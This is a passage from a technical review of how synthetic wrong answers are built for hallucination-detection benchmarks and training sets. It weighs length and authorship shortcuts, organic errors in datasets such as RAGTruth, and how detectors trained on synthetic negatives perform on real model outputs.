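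In PHANTOM, unlike in HaluEval, Llama 3.3 70B wrote both the faithful and the unfaithful answers, but their lengths still differed.

Chen, Zhu and Wang also measured the share of an answer's three-word sequences that occur in the context. The median is 0.545 for faithful answers and 0.338 for unfaithful ones. A detector that relies on this overlap is taking a shortcut that is harder to spot, because it does use the context, but only to match strings, not to compare meanings. It would also penalise good paraphrases, since a quarter of the faithful answers score below 0.150, lower than most of the unfaithful ones. Whether an answer contains a number is almost useless as a clue, since 71.1 percent of unfaithful answers and 66.9 percent of faithful ones contain one.

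### Who wrote the text

If people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, a detector could learn to recognise the model's style, even after a developer trims every answer to the same length. A test that measures how much a detector depends on authorship, or provenance, has to include correct answers written by models and wrong answers written by people.

Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Speech*, ran such a test on fake news. They collected news articles in English, Russian and Kazakh and had language models write versions with false or distorted content. They then fine-tuned small language models to tell the originals from the altered versions. These detectors received only the text to be judged, without the original article or other evidence. On written text, they still reached a macro-F1 of 0.75 to 0.89.

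In this training data, every true article is by a person and every altered one is by a model. To separate the two factors, Aristombayeva and colleagues assembled four groups of Russian texts:

- 290 original articles that the detectors had not seen in training;
- 290 false stories that a Kazakhstani fact-checking organisation had debunked;
- rewrites of the 290 original articles by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, with instructions to keep every fact;
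- altered articles from the synthetic test set.

The table gives the share of each group that two of the detectors flagged as false.

| Text | ReMBERT | mDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| True, written by people | 35.2% | 22.1% |
| False, written by people | 100% | 96.2% |
| True, rewritten by a model | 100% | 58.6% |
| False, written by a model | 98.6% | 89.3% |

Rewriting true articles without changing their facts raised ReMBERT's flag rate from 35.2 to 100 percent. ReMBERT could not distinguish true from false model-written text at all. mDeBERTa did somewhat better, flagging 89.3 percent of the false model-written texts and 58.6 percent of the true ones, but the rewriting alone still raised its false alarm rate by more than 36 percentage points.

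Aristombayeva and colleagues conclude that the detectors respond to both truth and authorship, since both detectors flagged far more of the false human-written stories than of the true ones. But the false stories also differ from the news articles in source and register, as the paper acknowledges, and 65 of the 290 had been machine-translated from Kazakh. ReMBERT flagged nearly everything except original news articles, so it may just have learned what a professional news article looks like. Even so, it would be right about 82 percent of the time on an even mix of true and false human-written stories, which would look like successful transfer.

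The study's task differs from RAG because the detector doesn't see the source article. It has only style and its own knowledge to go on, so it probably relies on style more than a detector that receives the context. The study shows that fine-tuning on synthetic errors can produce a detector of machine-written text, but not how often this happens in RAG. If it did happen there, the effect would be severe, because a model writes every answer, including the faithful ones.

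### Real errors are often longer too

A defender of HaluEval could reply that length is a legitimate clue, because models also write more when they are wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions from three datasets without giving them any documents, and used GPT-4o mini to judge the answers. The wrong answers tended to be longer, even though nobody had asked the models to make mistakes.

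Length alone gave an average AUC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how far their meanings diverge, takes much more computation and scored 0.77 and 0.73. Perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer was under the model that wrote it, scored higher than length for Llama (0.78) but lower for Mistral (0.64).

The paper suggests that models elaborate to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that one mistake leads to others. Longer answers are also more likely to contain an unsupported claim simply because they make more claims. If each claim has a 5 percent chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, an answer with one claim is unfaithful 5 percent of the time and an answer with ten claims about 40 percent of the time. This may partly explain a large gap in length in *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret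 chest X-rays. Outputs with errors averaged 1,297 characters and those without errors 402, and length alone distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.782.

However, the clue is not always there. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) tested answer length, prompt length, final punctuation and number of digits on TriviaQA, using answers from Llama 3.2 3B, and all four were close to chance or pointed weakly in the wrong direction. *The Illusion of Progress* reports an AUC of 0.64 for length on the same dataset with a larger Llama model. Part of that difference may come from refusals, which that paper counts as hallucinations. A refusal is usually longer than a one-word answer, so counting it as a hallucination would strengthen the link between length and error even though it contains no false claim.

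This is only a partial defense of benchmarks like HaluEval. The 25-character rule flags 95 percent of HaluEval's wrong answers and 10 percent of its correct ones, so length alone has an AUC of roughly 0.92 or higher. On the organic answers in *The Illusion of Progress*, the average AUC of length is less than half as far above 0.5, the score for random guessing. HotpotQA's short answers better explain most of HaluEval's gap, although the paper cites HaluEval as further evidence of a "fundamental relationship" between length and hallucination.

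A real correlation between answer length and faithfulness may help a developer decide which answers to check first, but a detector still has to read the context to tell whether it gives 1924 or 1931.

Labeling can also make length an artificial clue to organic errors. Many studies label an answer as wrong if its ROUGE score, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below this threshold, whether or not they were correct. In the same paper, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers to one set of questions four times raised the measured AUC from 0.852 to 0.964, although this added no new information.

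### Checking for shortcuts

The first check is to read some of the data. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes what can happen without this check. A five-token limit meant for one-letter verdicts also applied when DeepSeek wrote wrong answers in Turkish, cutting them to a few words. The judge model, GLM, then picked the faithful answer in only 64 percent of pairs, compared with 96 percent of English pairs from HaluEval. The effect disappeared once Ballı corrected the limit. Before then, it had looked like a weakness in Turkish, and increasing the sample from 50 to 500 pairs and switching to another generator had both seemed to confirm this. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items from each condition and reporting their lengths before calculating any score.

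The next check is a length-only baseline, in which the developer finds the best length cutoff on the training data and applies it to the test data. If a detector scores 94 percent and the cutoff scores 93, the test gives almost no evidence that the detector reads the context. Scoring the detector separately on answers of similar length also helps. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides outputs into four equal groups by length. Hallucinations make up 45 percent of the shortest group and 70 percent of the longest, so length helps predict them. But the paper's main detector has an AUC of at least 0.955 within every group, where length can't help much. For the longest tenth of outputs, the AUC is 0.865, based on only 31 examples.

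An answer-only classifier tests for more than length cues. The developer trains the same model on the same labels but leaves out the context. On a balanced set, its accuracy should be close to 50 percent. If it is well above that, the model can predict labels from the answers alone. It may be using style, but it may also be using knowledge, since a model can recognise a false statement about a famous event without a document. For context relevance, the equivalent is a question-only classifier, which would show whether IBM's generated questions are recognisable by their style.

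*Fence* (2026) tests authorship more directly. It prompts a language model to pick the synthetic sample from a pair of one real and one synthetic, using language patterns alone and ignoring whether either sample agrees with the context. If the model is right only about half the time, the style differences are probably small, although a classifier trained for the purpose might find some that a prompted model misses.

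These baselines test the dataset. A developer can test a finished detector by shuffling the contexts so that each answer is paired with an unrelated passage. Nearly every answer is then ungrounded, so a detector that reads the context should flag nearly all of them. A detector that uses the 25-character rule would give the same verdicts as before and still pass about 90 percent of HaluEval's correct answers.

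Shuffling doesn't expose a detector that only matches words, because an unrelated passage shares few words with the answer. A stricter test keeps the passage but changes the fact that supports the answer. If the lighthouse history now gives 1931 instead of 1924, a detector that accepted the answer "In 1924" should flag that answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) applies a similar idea to detectors that are supposed to judge a model's reasoning. The paper either replaces the final answer with the correct one or deletes the steps that announce it. Several detectors' scores differed greatly between the two versions, so they depended more on the final answer than on the reasoning.

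### Same author, same length

The most direct remedy is to have one model write both correct and wrong answers under the same length limit. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) does this for a study of how well people spot hallucinations. It uses one prompt to request a genuine answer and a second to request a version with a small or large error, both in two to three sentences. The questions come without documents, but the method would work equally well with them.

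Separate prompts for true and hallucinated answers can create a new shortcut if they don't share a length limit. In *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025), the prompt for true answers specifies "detailed responses", while the prompt for hallucinations supplies the right answer and sets no length. The true answers could easily be longer than the false ones, which would reverse HaluEval's pattern.

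The table compares these recipes with some from earlier sections.

| Data | Author of correct answers | Author of wrong answers | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | people, through HotpotQA | ChatGPT | limit in the prompt, often exceeded |
| PHANTOM | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | wrong answers twice as long |
| ARES, strong negatives | FLAN-T5 XXL | FLAN-T5 XXL | depends on the examples in the prompt |
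| Granite Guardian, if IBM used the rewritten answers | the generator | the generator | nearly equal in the worked example |
| *Catch Me if You Search* | a language model | a language model | two to three sentences for both |

The paraphrased correct answers in Face4RAG and the edited passages in Faithfulness-QA also make it harder for an answer-only classifier to succeed.

The difference in word overlap is also smaller when the model edits a correct answer instead of writing a new one. Chen, Zhu and Wang had a model produce nine types of error for the PHANTOM questions, mostly through targeted changes, and checked each result. About 430 of the 4,085 answers turned out to be faithful. These are a useful comparison group because the same model wrote them under the same instructions. Their average overlap with the context was 0.321, compared with 0.271 for the answers that did contain errors.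 That difference of 0.05 is much smaller than the gap of 0.21 between the medians in the original data.

A developer can also discard the prepared wrong answers. *CHORD* (2026) keeps HaluEval's questions and passages but has language models write new answers from the passage. The models never see HaluEval's wrong answer, which serves only as a reference for evaluation. This removes the difference in authorship, but the developer then has to label which answers are wrong.

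## Do synthetic negatives resemble the errors models make?

Even when synthetic negatives match correct answers in length and authorship, their errors may differ from the ones models make when they try to answer properly. Comparing the two requires a collection of organic errors. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) call benchmarks of organic errors "natural" and add a "semi-natural" group between these and the synthetic ones. In this group, a model makes its own mistakes under conditions that make mistakes likely, as when ChatGPT answered WikiEval's questions without the Wikipedia page.

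### What organic errors look like

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. Each model did the same 2,965 tasks. It answered an everyday question from three web passages in 989 of them, and in the rest it summarised a news article or described a restaurant or nightlife venue from Yelp data. Annotators marked the exact words that the source did not support and sorted them into four types. The examples in the table are invented and refer to the Marrow Point lighthouse.

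| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | plainly contradicts the source | "The keepers switched to electricity in 1931." |
| Subtle conflict | uses a term that shifts the meaning | "The keepers abandoned the lighthouse in 1988." |
| Evident baseless information | adds an invented fact | "The new lamp came from Sweden." |
| Subtle baseless information | adds an inference or sentiment | "The keepers welcomed the change." |

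Two annotators labeled each answer independently. They agreed on 91.8 percent of answers but only 78.8 percent of the marked passages, and a third review followed when they differed considerably. Unsupported details, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards, count as errors even if they may be true, but they carry an extra tag so that users of the data can treat them differently.

In RAGTruth, baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in question answering. IBM's prompt tells the generator to take the wrong answer from the document, so it is unlikely to produce baseless information. The share of question-answering responses with errors ranged from about 5 percent for GPT-4 to 52 percent for Llama 2 7B. Models also made some errors that few designers would think to request. For example, some models read blank fields in the Yelp data as "no", so they described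 a restaurant with no entry for Wi-Fi as not having it.

For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues took questions and contexts from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO, CovidQA and DROP, a dataset whose questions often require counting or arithmetic. The answers came from Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a commercial model that they could not name for legal reasons. Of the 3,224 answers in TRIVIA+, 1,123 are unfaithful. Half of its contexts are longer than 2,800 characters. The average context is about 1,300 characters in RAGTruth's question-answering part and 344 in HaluEval's.

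Eighteen annotators labelled the sentences as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (remarks that make no factual claim). In the first round, two annotators labelled each answer, and up to four more joined if they disagreed. Chen and colleagues then dropped the least reliable annotators and used three per answer for the remaining two thirds of the data. Agreement was only moderate (Fleiss's kappa of 0.46).

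The errors in TRIVIA+ differ from those in RAGTruth. The detection rates that Chen and colleagues report for each type imply that the test split has 197 answers with a contradiction and only 27 whose worst fault is a claim the source doesn't mention. Much of this is probably because they kept questions for which the commercial model's answer shared almost no words with the reference answer, which favours wrong answers over right answers with an invented detail. DROP also supplies about 60 percent of the unfaithful answers. The question selection moves TRIVIA+ towards what Belikova and Rykov define as the semi-natural group, although nobody altered the answers.

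The distribution of organic errors depends on the models, the questions and how the developer chose them, so synthetic errors have no single distribution to match.

### One detector, three datasets

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B separately on TRIVIA+ and on the question-answering parts of HaluEval and RAGTruth, and tested each version only on held-out examples from the same dataset. The results show how easily a trained classifier can separate faithful from unfaithful answers within a dataset, but not how well it transfers to another.

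The table also gives the F1 each version would have if half the test answers were unfaithful, calculated from its published precision, recall and accuracy. The untrained judge is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written prompt.

| Dataset | Unfaithful answers in test | Fine-tuned F1 | F1 at half unfaithful | Fine-tuned AUC | Untrained judge AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 50% | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.815 |
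| RAGTruth | about 18% | 0.671 | 0.78 | 0.871 | 0.825 |
| TRIVIA+ | about 35% | 0.663 | 0.75 | 0.777 | 0.766 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that non-organic errors are easier to detect. In their two-dimensional plot of the answers, HaluEval's wrong answers are separate from its correct ones, while the organic errors overlap with the faithful answers. But the datasets differ in several other ways that could lower the scores on organic errors.

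The share of unfaithful answers in a dataset affects F1 even if the detector stays the same. Equalising that share closes about a third of the F1 gap between HaluEval and RAGTruth and a quarter of the gap between HaluEval and TRIVIA+.

On TRIVIA+, the fine-tuned detector's F1 also varies with context length, from 0.725 for contexts under 1,000 characters to 0.504 for those over 5,000. Part of the weakness on long contexts may come from training, because Chen and colleagues left out the longest 16 percent of the training examples. But even the F1 for short contexts is far below the score on HaluEval, where contexts are similarly short.

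HaluEval also has more training data, with 20,000 question-answering examples compared with 5,934 in RAGTruth and 3,224 in TRIVIA+. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with training sets of equal size, so the effect of the size difference is unknown.

Label quality is the most serious rival explanation, at least for RAGTruth. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check the labels of 2,675 RAGTruth test answers from all three tasks, and two of the researchers reviewed the 1,546 cases where the model disagreed with the labels. In 676 of these, the reviewers found at least one error where the original annotators had marked none. The review increased the number of answers labelled unfaithful by a factor of 1.68. If the reviewers were right and kept all the original error labels, a perfect detector tested on the old labels would have a precision of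 1 / 1.68 = 0.60 and an F1 of about 0.75.

A fine-tuned detector can exceed that figure by learning which errors the annotators tended to mark. The reviewers, who were developing a detector that flags many errors, may also have applied a stricter standard than the original annotators. Even so, some of the detections counted as false alarms on RAGTruth are probably correct.

The fine-tuned detector's predictions matched 99.6 percent of HaluEval's labels, although no human had checked those labels. If the detector were always right about whether an answer was supported, at most 0.4 percent of the labels could be wrong, a lower error rate than any published audit of a comparable dataset has found. More likely, its predictions also match the wrong labels, because it has learned to recognise how an answer was produced.

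The untrained judge's results support this. Its AUC is almost the same on HaluEval and RAGTruth, so HaluEval's errors are not especially obvious to a model that has not seen its labels. Training makes them easy to separate, and the gap in answer length is an obvious signal for a detector to learn. The comparison is good evidence that HaluEval contains signals that organic errors lack, but much weaker evidence that its factual mistakes are cruder.

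### Is HaluEval real or synthetic?

Chen and colleagues classify HaluEval as non-organic, and Belikova and Rykov classify it as synthetic. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) instead describes it as a benchmark of real hallucinations and draws a different conclusion from it.

Sinha tested detectors that measure the distance between an answer and its context using three scores. The first compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The second uses an entailment model, and the third counts words in the answer that have no close match in the context. Sinha averaged the three scores and set a separate threshold for each dataset, aiming to flag 95 percent of wrong answers. Coverage, or recall, is the share of wrong test answers that the detector flagged.

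| Dataset | Source of the wrong answers | Coverage | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | six models answering normally | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 writing biographies | 96.5% | 50% |

The swapped answers had an average distance of 0.49 and the faithful ones 0.11, with no overlap between the two groups. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.33 and 0.30. The RAGTruth result comes from only 65 faithful answers, so the actual false positive rate could be from about 77 to 95 percent, but even 77 percent would make the detector useless.

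The disagreement over HaluEval's status may arise because it contains both naturally occurring and synthetic errors. One part has 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses to general requests, and human labellers found hallucinations in 977 of them. For the question-answering part, Li and colleagues told ChatGPT to act as a "hallucination answer generator" and gave it the right answer to distort, so the wrong answers are synthetic even though a real model wrote them. Sinha describes a test on wrong answers paired with correct ones, and only the synthetic part of HaluEval has such pairs.

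In Sinha's results, swapped answers are easy to detect with similarity scores, but prompted errors are as hard to detect as the organic errors in RAGTruth. A swapped answer comes from a different question, whereas Li and colleagues asked for plausible answers and kept the more convincing of two. Prompted errors are much more like organic ones than swapped answers are in how close they stay to the context.

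The reclassification also weakens Sinha's conclusion that embeddings become less effective as models improve because better models make more plausible mistakes. HaluEval can't support this conclusion, since its prompt called for plausible errors. RAGTruth could, but the false positive rate on it was about the same for OpenAI's models (89 percent), Llama 2 (86 percent) and Mistral (88 percent).

Similarity scores do no better than guessing on HaluEval, even though a trained classifier nearly solves it, because they always rate an answer as more likely to be wrong the further it is from the context. But most of HaluEval's wrong answers are much longer than its correct ones. A wrong sentence about the lighthouse would repeat the passage's subject and much of its wording, so its embedding may be closer to the passage than that of the bare answer "1924".

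Sinha's figures are consistent with this. The detector flags answers that are far from their contexts, on the assumption that wrong answers are farther away than correct ones. But at a threshold that flagged 80.6 percent of HaluEval's wrong answers, it also flagged 90.2 percent of the correct ones, so the answers closest to their contexts were more often wrong than right. A fine-tuned classifier isn't tied to that rule, so it can learn to treat length as a sign of error.

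A model that reads both texts can also find many of these errors without being trained for the task. GPT-4o mini caught 67 percent of the wrong HaluEval answers and flagged 7 percent of the correct ones. Sinha estimates that the similarity scores would flag about 78 percent of the correct answers if they were set to catch the same share of wrong ones.

### The case for injected errors

Organic errors, the ones models make on their own, are scarce and expensive to label. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) adds that these errors appear unpredictably and vary between models. It also says that injecting errors lets developers generate new test items in case old ones leak into training data.

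*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for this argument from a benchmark of conversations about Korean finance. Each unfaithful conversation contains a single injected error of one of five types. The answer can contradict the context, add something unverifiable or miss the question. The other two types are false refusal, where the model declines to answer although the documents contain the answer, and false acceptance, where it answers although they don't.

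To see whether these errors occur naturally, Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each respond normally at 404 points in the conversations. GPT-5 mini then found errors in 282 of the 808 responses. They also report 224 errors that experts confirmed in a deployed financial service.

| Error type | Two models answering normally | Deployed service | Injected test set |
|---|---|---|---|
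| Contradictory | 7% | 20% | 39% |
| Unverifiable | 5% | 37% | 19% |
| Irrelevant | 1% | 9% | 19% |
| False refusal | 67% | 5% | 13% |
| False acceptance | 21% | 29% | 10% |

All five error types occurred, but only 3 of the 808 responses were irrelevant. At that rate, a developer would need about 27,000 responses to collect 100 examples. GPT-4o produced 186 of the 189 false refusals, and Gemini produced 44 of the 58 false acceptances. A test set built from one model's errors would therefore mostly measure the errors that model tends to make. Cho and colleagues conclude that a balanced evaluation requires injecting errors.

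The argument is sound for a developer who wants to test each error type separately. But the shares of injected error types match neither natural sample, so an overall score on the benchmark doesn't predict performance in the deployed service. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this and call their data a "controlled stress test". The natural samples also differ from each other, most of all in false refusals, which made up 67 percent of errors in one and 5 percent in the other.

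Even when a type of error occurs in natural outputs, injected examples of it may be unrealistic. Cho and colleagues had both GPT-4o and Gemini inject errors into the same conversations. GPT-4o's irrelevant answers tended to be clearly off topic, while Gemini's used a nearby fact from the same document, such as the date a regulation took effect in response to a question about when monitoring of the preparations would begin. As a detector, GPT-5 caught 82 percent of GPT-4o's irrelevant answers but only 41 percent of Gemini's. The two sets can't both be as hard to detect as natural irrelevant answers, and three natural examples are too few to tell which is closer.

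Refusal errors are common, but synthetic data can leave them out. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) argues that synthetic RAG benchmarks "inherently omit" questions that the documents can't support, leaving refusals untested. K-FinHallu is a counterexample. IBM's recipe also produces unanswerable questions, but it doesn't generate answers to them, so it yields no examples of a model answering when it should have refused, or refusing when it should have answered.

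### What short-answer seeds leave out

In RAGTruth, answers to questions average 119 words, and unfaithful ones contain an average of 1.7 marked errors. Much of an unfaithful answer is often supported, and the errors tend to come towards the end. A negative made from a HotpotQA or SQuAD answer usually makes a single claim, which is wrong. A detector trained only on such examples gets no practice at finding one unsupported clause among several supported sentences. K-FinHallu's responses are also short, at about 16 words, and Cho and colleagues note that their design excludes errors that occur together or build on each other.

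Short answers also leave little to overstate. An answer such as "American" contains no qualification that a generator could remove. Yet overstatement was common among the errors that Yu and colleagues found when they reviewed RAGTruth. Of 3,540 passages they newly marked as errors, 38.6 percent were unsupported generalisations, the largest group, and another 17.5 percent stated an inference as fact. In one of the generalisations, the source describes a country as the easiest place from which to enter another, and the answer calls it a "common route". In an example of the second type, the source discusses whether a fraternity could sue a magazine for defamation, and the answer presents this tentative legal reasoning as firm conclusions. Face4RAG includes over-generalisations, but its seeds are long answers.

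Longer answers can also merge facts that the source keeps separate. In an example from Niu and colleagues, a passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures are between 24 and 30 weeks. The model's answer gives the time for an appointment as "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". In an example from Yu and colleagues, the source describes an illness that affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the answer lists 100 passengers and 5 crew.

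IBM's prompt could produce an error like the ultrasound one, especially from a HotpotQA seed, which supplies two articles whose details can be mixed up. But the wrong date range would be the whole answer, whereas in RAGTruth it is one item in a list of advice, after a correct item about when an ultrasound can show the baby's sex.

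## Do detectors trained on synthetic negatives work on real outputs?

Training and testing on the same dataset, as Chen and colleagues did, can't show whether a detector trained on synthetic negatives would catch errors in real outputs. To test that, a developer needs ordinary model outputs that people have labelled. The developer also needs the model's score before training, because a general language model can already spot many unsupported answers. If the model scores 83 percent before training and 84 percent after, the synthetic negatives have added almost nothing.

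### Granite Guardian on summaries and dialogue

Padhi and colleagues tested groundedness on nine datasets from TRUE, a 2022 collection of texts labelled as consistent or inconsistent with a source. The table compares the AUCs of the 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian and Bespoke-MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter detector trained on synthetic data generated by Llama 3.1.

| Dataset | Text to judge | Granite Guardian 8B | Bespoke-MiniCheck 7B |
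|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | summaries of XSum news articles | 0.719 | 0.817 |
| QAGS-XSum | summaries of XSum news articles | 0.836 | 0.907 |
| QAGS-CNN/DM | summaries of other news articles | 0.890 | 0.882 |
| SummEval | summaries of other news articles | 0.822 | 0.851 |
| FRANK | summaries of both kinds | 0.898 | 0.924 |
| BEGIN | dialogue replies | 0.781 | 0.806 |
| Q² | dialogue replies | 0.913 | 0.870 |
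| DialFact | claims from conversations | 0.946 | 0.931 |
| PAWS | pairs of similar sentences | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| Mean | | 0.854 | 0.873 |

Granite Guardian came second of the five detectors compared. It was slightly better than Bespoke-MiniCheck on dialogue (0.880 on average, against 0.869) and worse on summaries (0.833 against 0.876). It fell furthest behind on the two datasets that contain only XSum summaries. IBM's prompt takes its wrong answers from the document, so the detector's training data may have included too few invented details. Padhi and colleagues don't break the results down by type of error, so this explanation is a guess.

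None of the nine datasets contains answers to questions based on retrieved passages. PAWS doesn't contain model errors. Its sentence pairs come from swapping words and from translating sentences into another language and back, and people then rated the pairs.

The summaries are also old, from papers published in 2020 and 2021, and newer models may make errors that are harder to detect. Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, ran a detector based on GPT-3.5 on four datasets of different ages. Its F1 was 0.78 on MNBM but 0.13 on a dataset from late 2023 that includes GPT-4 outputs. Part of that drop probably comes from differences in the share of errors between the datasets. About 90 percent of MNBM's summaries are inconsistent, so a detector that flagged every summary would have an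 F1 of 0.95 if inconsistent summaries are the positive class.

Granite Guardian was also trained on the human-written pairs in MNLI and SNLI, and two older detectors in the same comparison suggest that this kind of data can account for much of its performance. An 11-billion-parameter model trained on ANLI, a set of entailment pairs that people wrote to mislead a model, has a mean AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.800 for the 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian. WeCheck, which has only 0.4 billion parameters, was trained on entailment data and then on model-written text with automatic labels. It reached 0.850, almost the same as the larger Granite Guardian. A detector can therefore score this well on TRUE without training on IBM's prompted wrong answers.

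In Granite Guardian's favour, it also has to detect violence, profanity and several other risks, while its rivals check only groundedness. But Padhi and colleagues don't report how the underlying Granite 3.0 model scored before it was trained as a detector, so the gain from that training is unknown. They left out the relevance criteria because, they say, the field hasn't yet settled on standard tests for them.

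### How much does synthetic training add?

*MiniCheck* (2024) offers stronger evidence for training on synthetic errors. It describes a 770-million-parameter detector trained on factual errors that GPT-4 wrote in a structured procedure. The data was meant to teach the detector to check every fact in a claim and to combine information from several sentences. For example, checking the claim that the Marrow Point lighthouse's lamp burned paraffin for about fifty years requires finding two dates in the lighthouse's history, the year it was built and the year it switched from paraffin.

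*MiniCheck* introduced the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, which now includes RAGTruth. On this benchmark, the paper's detector was as accurate as GPT-4 at 1/400 of the cost. GPT-4 also wrote the errors in the detector's training data, so the result shows that synthetic data can bring a small model up to the level of the model that generated the data. It leaves open whether such data can improve a model that is already good at the task.

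Bergeron and colleagues provide the baseline needed to answer this question. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to make a detector called HalluGuard. Llama 3.3 rewrote web documents in 18 styles, such as reports and dialogues, then wrote training claims from the rewritten versions. Half of the ungrounded claims were meant to contradict the document and half to add outside information. For each claim, they paired a verdict and explanation from Qwen3-32B with one from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, and trained HalluGuard to prefer the Qwen3-32B response. HalluGuard therefore learned from a larger model's reasoning as well as from the synthetic negatives.

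The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of ungrounded claims a detector flags and the share of grounded claims it passes. Random guessing gives 50 percent.

| Model | Training for this task | LLM-AggreFact mean | RAGTruth part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 77.6 | 85.9 |
| MiniCheck-7B | synthetic errors | 77.4 | 84.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none | 77.2 | 86.1 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | IBM's mixture | 76.5 | 82.2 |
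| GPT-4o | none | 75.9 | 84.3 |
| HalluGuard 4B | synthetic errors and Qwen3-32B's reasoning | 75.7 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | none | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Training raised Qwen3-4B's mean by 1.9 points, closing about half of the gap to Qwen3-32B. Almost all of the gain came from two of the 11 datasets. HalluGuard gained 11.2 points on WiCE, whose claims come from Wikipedia articles, and 8.8 on ClaimVerify. It got worse on five datasets and gained 0.3 points on RAGTruth, the dataset closest to its intended use.

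This is also the closest result to a RAG test of Granite Guardian. Version 3.3 scored 82.2 percent on RAGTruth, below the untrained Qwen3-4B, which has half as many parameters, but version 3.3 may not use the 2024 recipe. Bergeron and colleagues ran the Qwen models and HalluGuard with their own prompt and took the other scores from a public leaderboard, so differences of a point or two may come from the prompts.

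The ablations suggest that HalluGuard's reasoning mattered more than careful filtering of the data. When Bergeron and colleagues stopped the model from reasoning before its verdict, its mean score fell by 8.1 points and its RAGTruth score by 21.8. Skipping the final filter led to a drop of only 0.4 points.

A version trained to imitate the good explanations, without the poor ones for contrast, scored 48.1 percent. That is below chance, so poor judgment of claims can't be the only cause. Bergeron and colleagues counted every badly formatted response as wrong, which probably explains part of the low score. For the same reason, some of HalluGuard's gain over Qwen3-4B may come from better formatting.

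A balanced accuracy of 84 percent still allows many false alarms. RAGTruth's part of the benchmark has 16,311 claims, of which 1,266 are labeled unsupported. HalluGuard flagged 984 of these, but it also flagged 1,396 claims labeled supported. Its precision is therefore 41 percent (984 of 2,380 flagged claims), and its F1 is 0.54. Some of the apparent false alarms are probably correct, because Yu and colleagues found many unmarked errors when they reviewed RAGTruth.

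### Same detector, different negatives

Zhang and colleagues compared how the same detector performs on dialogue after training on different recipes for synthetic negatives. They had GPT-4 reply as a chatbot to conversations from OpenDialKG, a dialogue dataset with supporting facts. Human annotators judged whether the conversation and the facts fully supported each of 402 replies. The 312 replies with the most confident labels became the test set.

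For training, they collected another 2,000 replies from the same chatbot. GPT-4 then rewrote each reply twice, once to make it faithful and once to make it hallucinated, using a prompt that named no types of error. They fine-tuned T5-base, a model with 223 million parameters, on the rewritten replies. They repeated this with two existing datasets, the dialogue part of HaluEval and FADE, whose creators changed the entities in human-written replies.

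| Training data | Faithful examples | Unfaithful examples | Macro-F1 on GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FADE | human replies | human replies with changed entities | 0.625 |
| HaluEval | human replies | ChatGPT's deliberate errors | 0.702 |
| Rewriting | GPT-4's replies, rewritten to be faithful | GPT-4's replies, rewritten to contain errors | 0.762 |

The choice of negatives matters, since the three trained detectors' scores range from 0.625 to 0.762. SCALE, an existing detector based on an entailment model, reached 0.687 without any dialogue negatives, which is better than the detector trained on FADE. A GPT-4 judge, though a much larger model, scored 0.608, slightly below the worst of the three trained detectors.

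Zhang and colleagues attribute the ranking to how closely the synthetic errors resemble the chatbot's own. The chatbot gave a person or thing an unsupported attribute in 54 percent of its unintended errors, and 53 percent of the rewritten errors were of this type. Only 5 percent of the chatbot's errors introduced a new entity, compared with 16 percent of the rewritten errors, 37 percent of HaluEval's and 67.5 percent of FADE's. Rewriting still doesn't reproduce the chatbot's full mix of errors, because 31 percent of the chatbot's errors fitted none of the categories, compared with 5 percent of the rewritten ones.

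Authorship could also explain the ranking. GPT-4 wrote every reply in the test set and every example in the rewritten training data. People wrote all the faithful examples in FADE and HaluEval, so a detector trained on them may flag too many of GPT-4's faithful replies. The experiment can't separate the effect of authorship from the effect of similar errors. A developer may not need to separate them, since rewriting a system's own outputs addresses both.

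Many of the labels in the rewritten data were wrong. Of 100 replies that Zhang and colleagues checked by hand, 41 were faithful before rewriting and only 51 were faithful after GPT-4 had tried to make them so. About half of the training examples labelled "faithful" therefore contained errors. The "hallucinated" labels were more reliable, as only 5 of 100 replies with that label were faithful. The detector still came first, which is an extreme case of what Chen and colleagues found on TRIVIA+, where noisy training labels did limited damage. The same data would make a very poor test set, and Zhang and colleagues intend it only for training.

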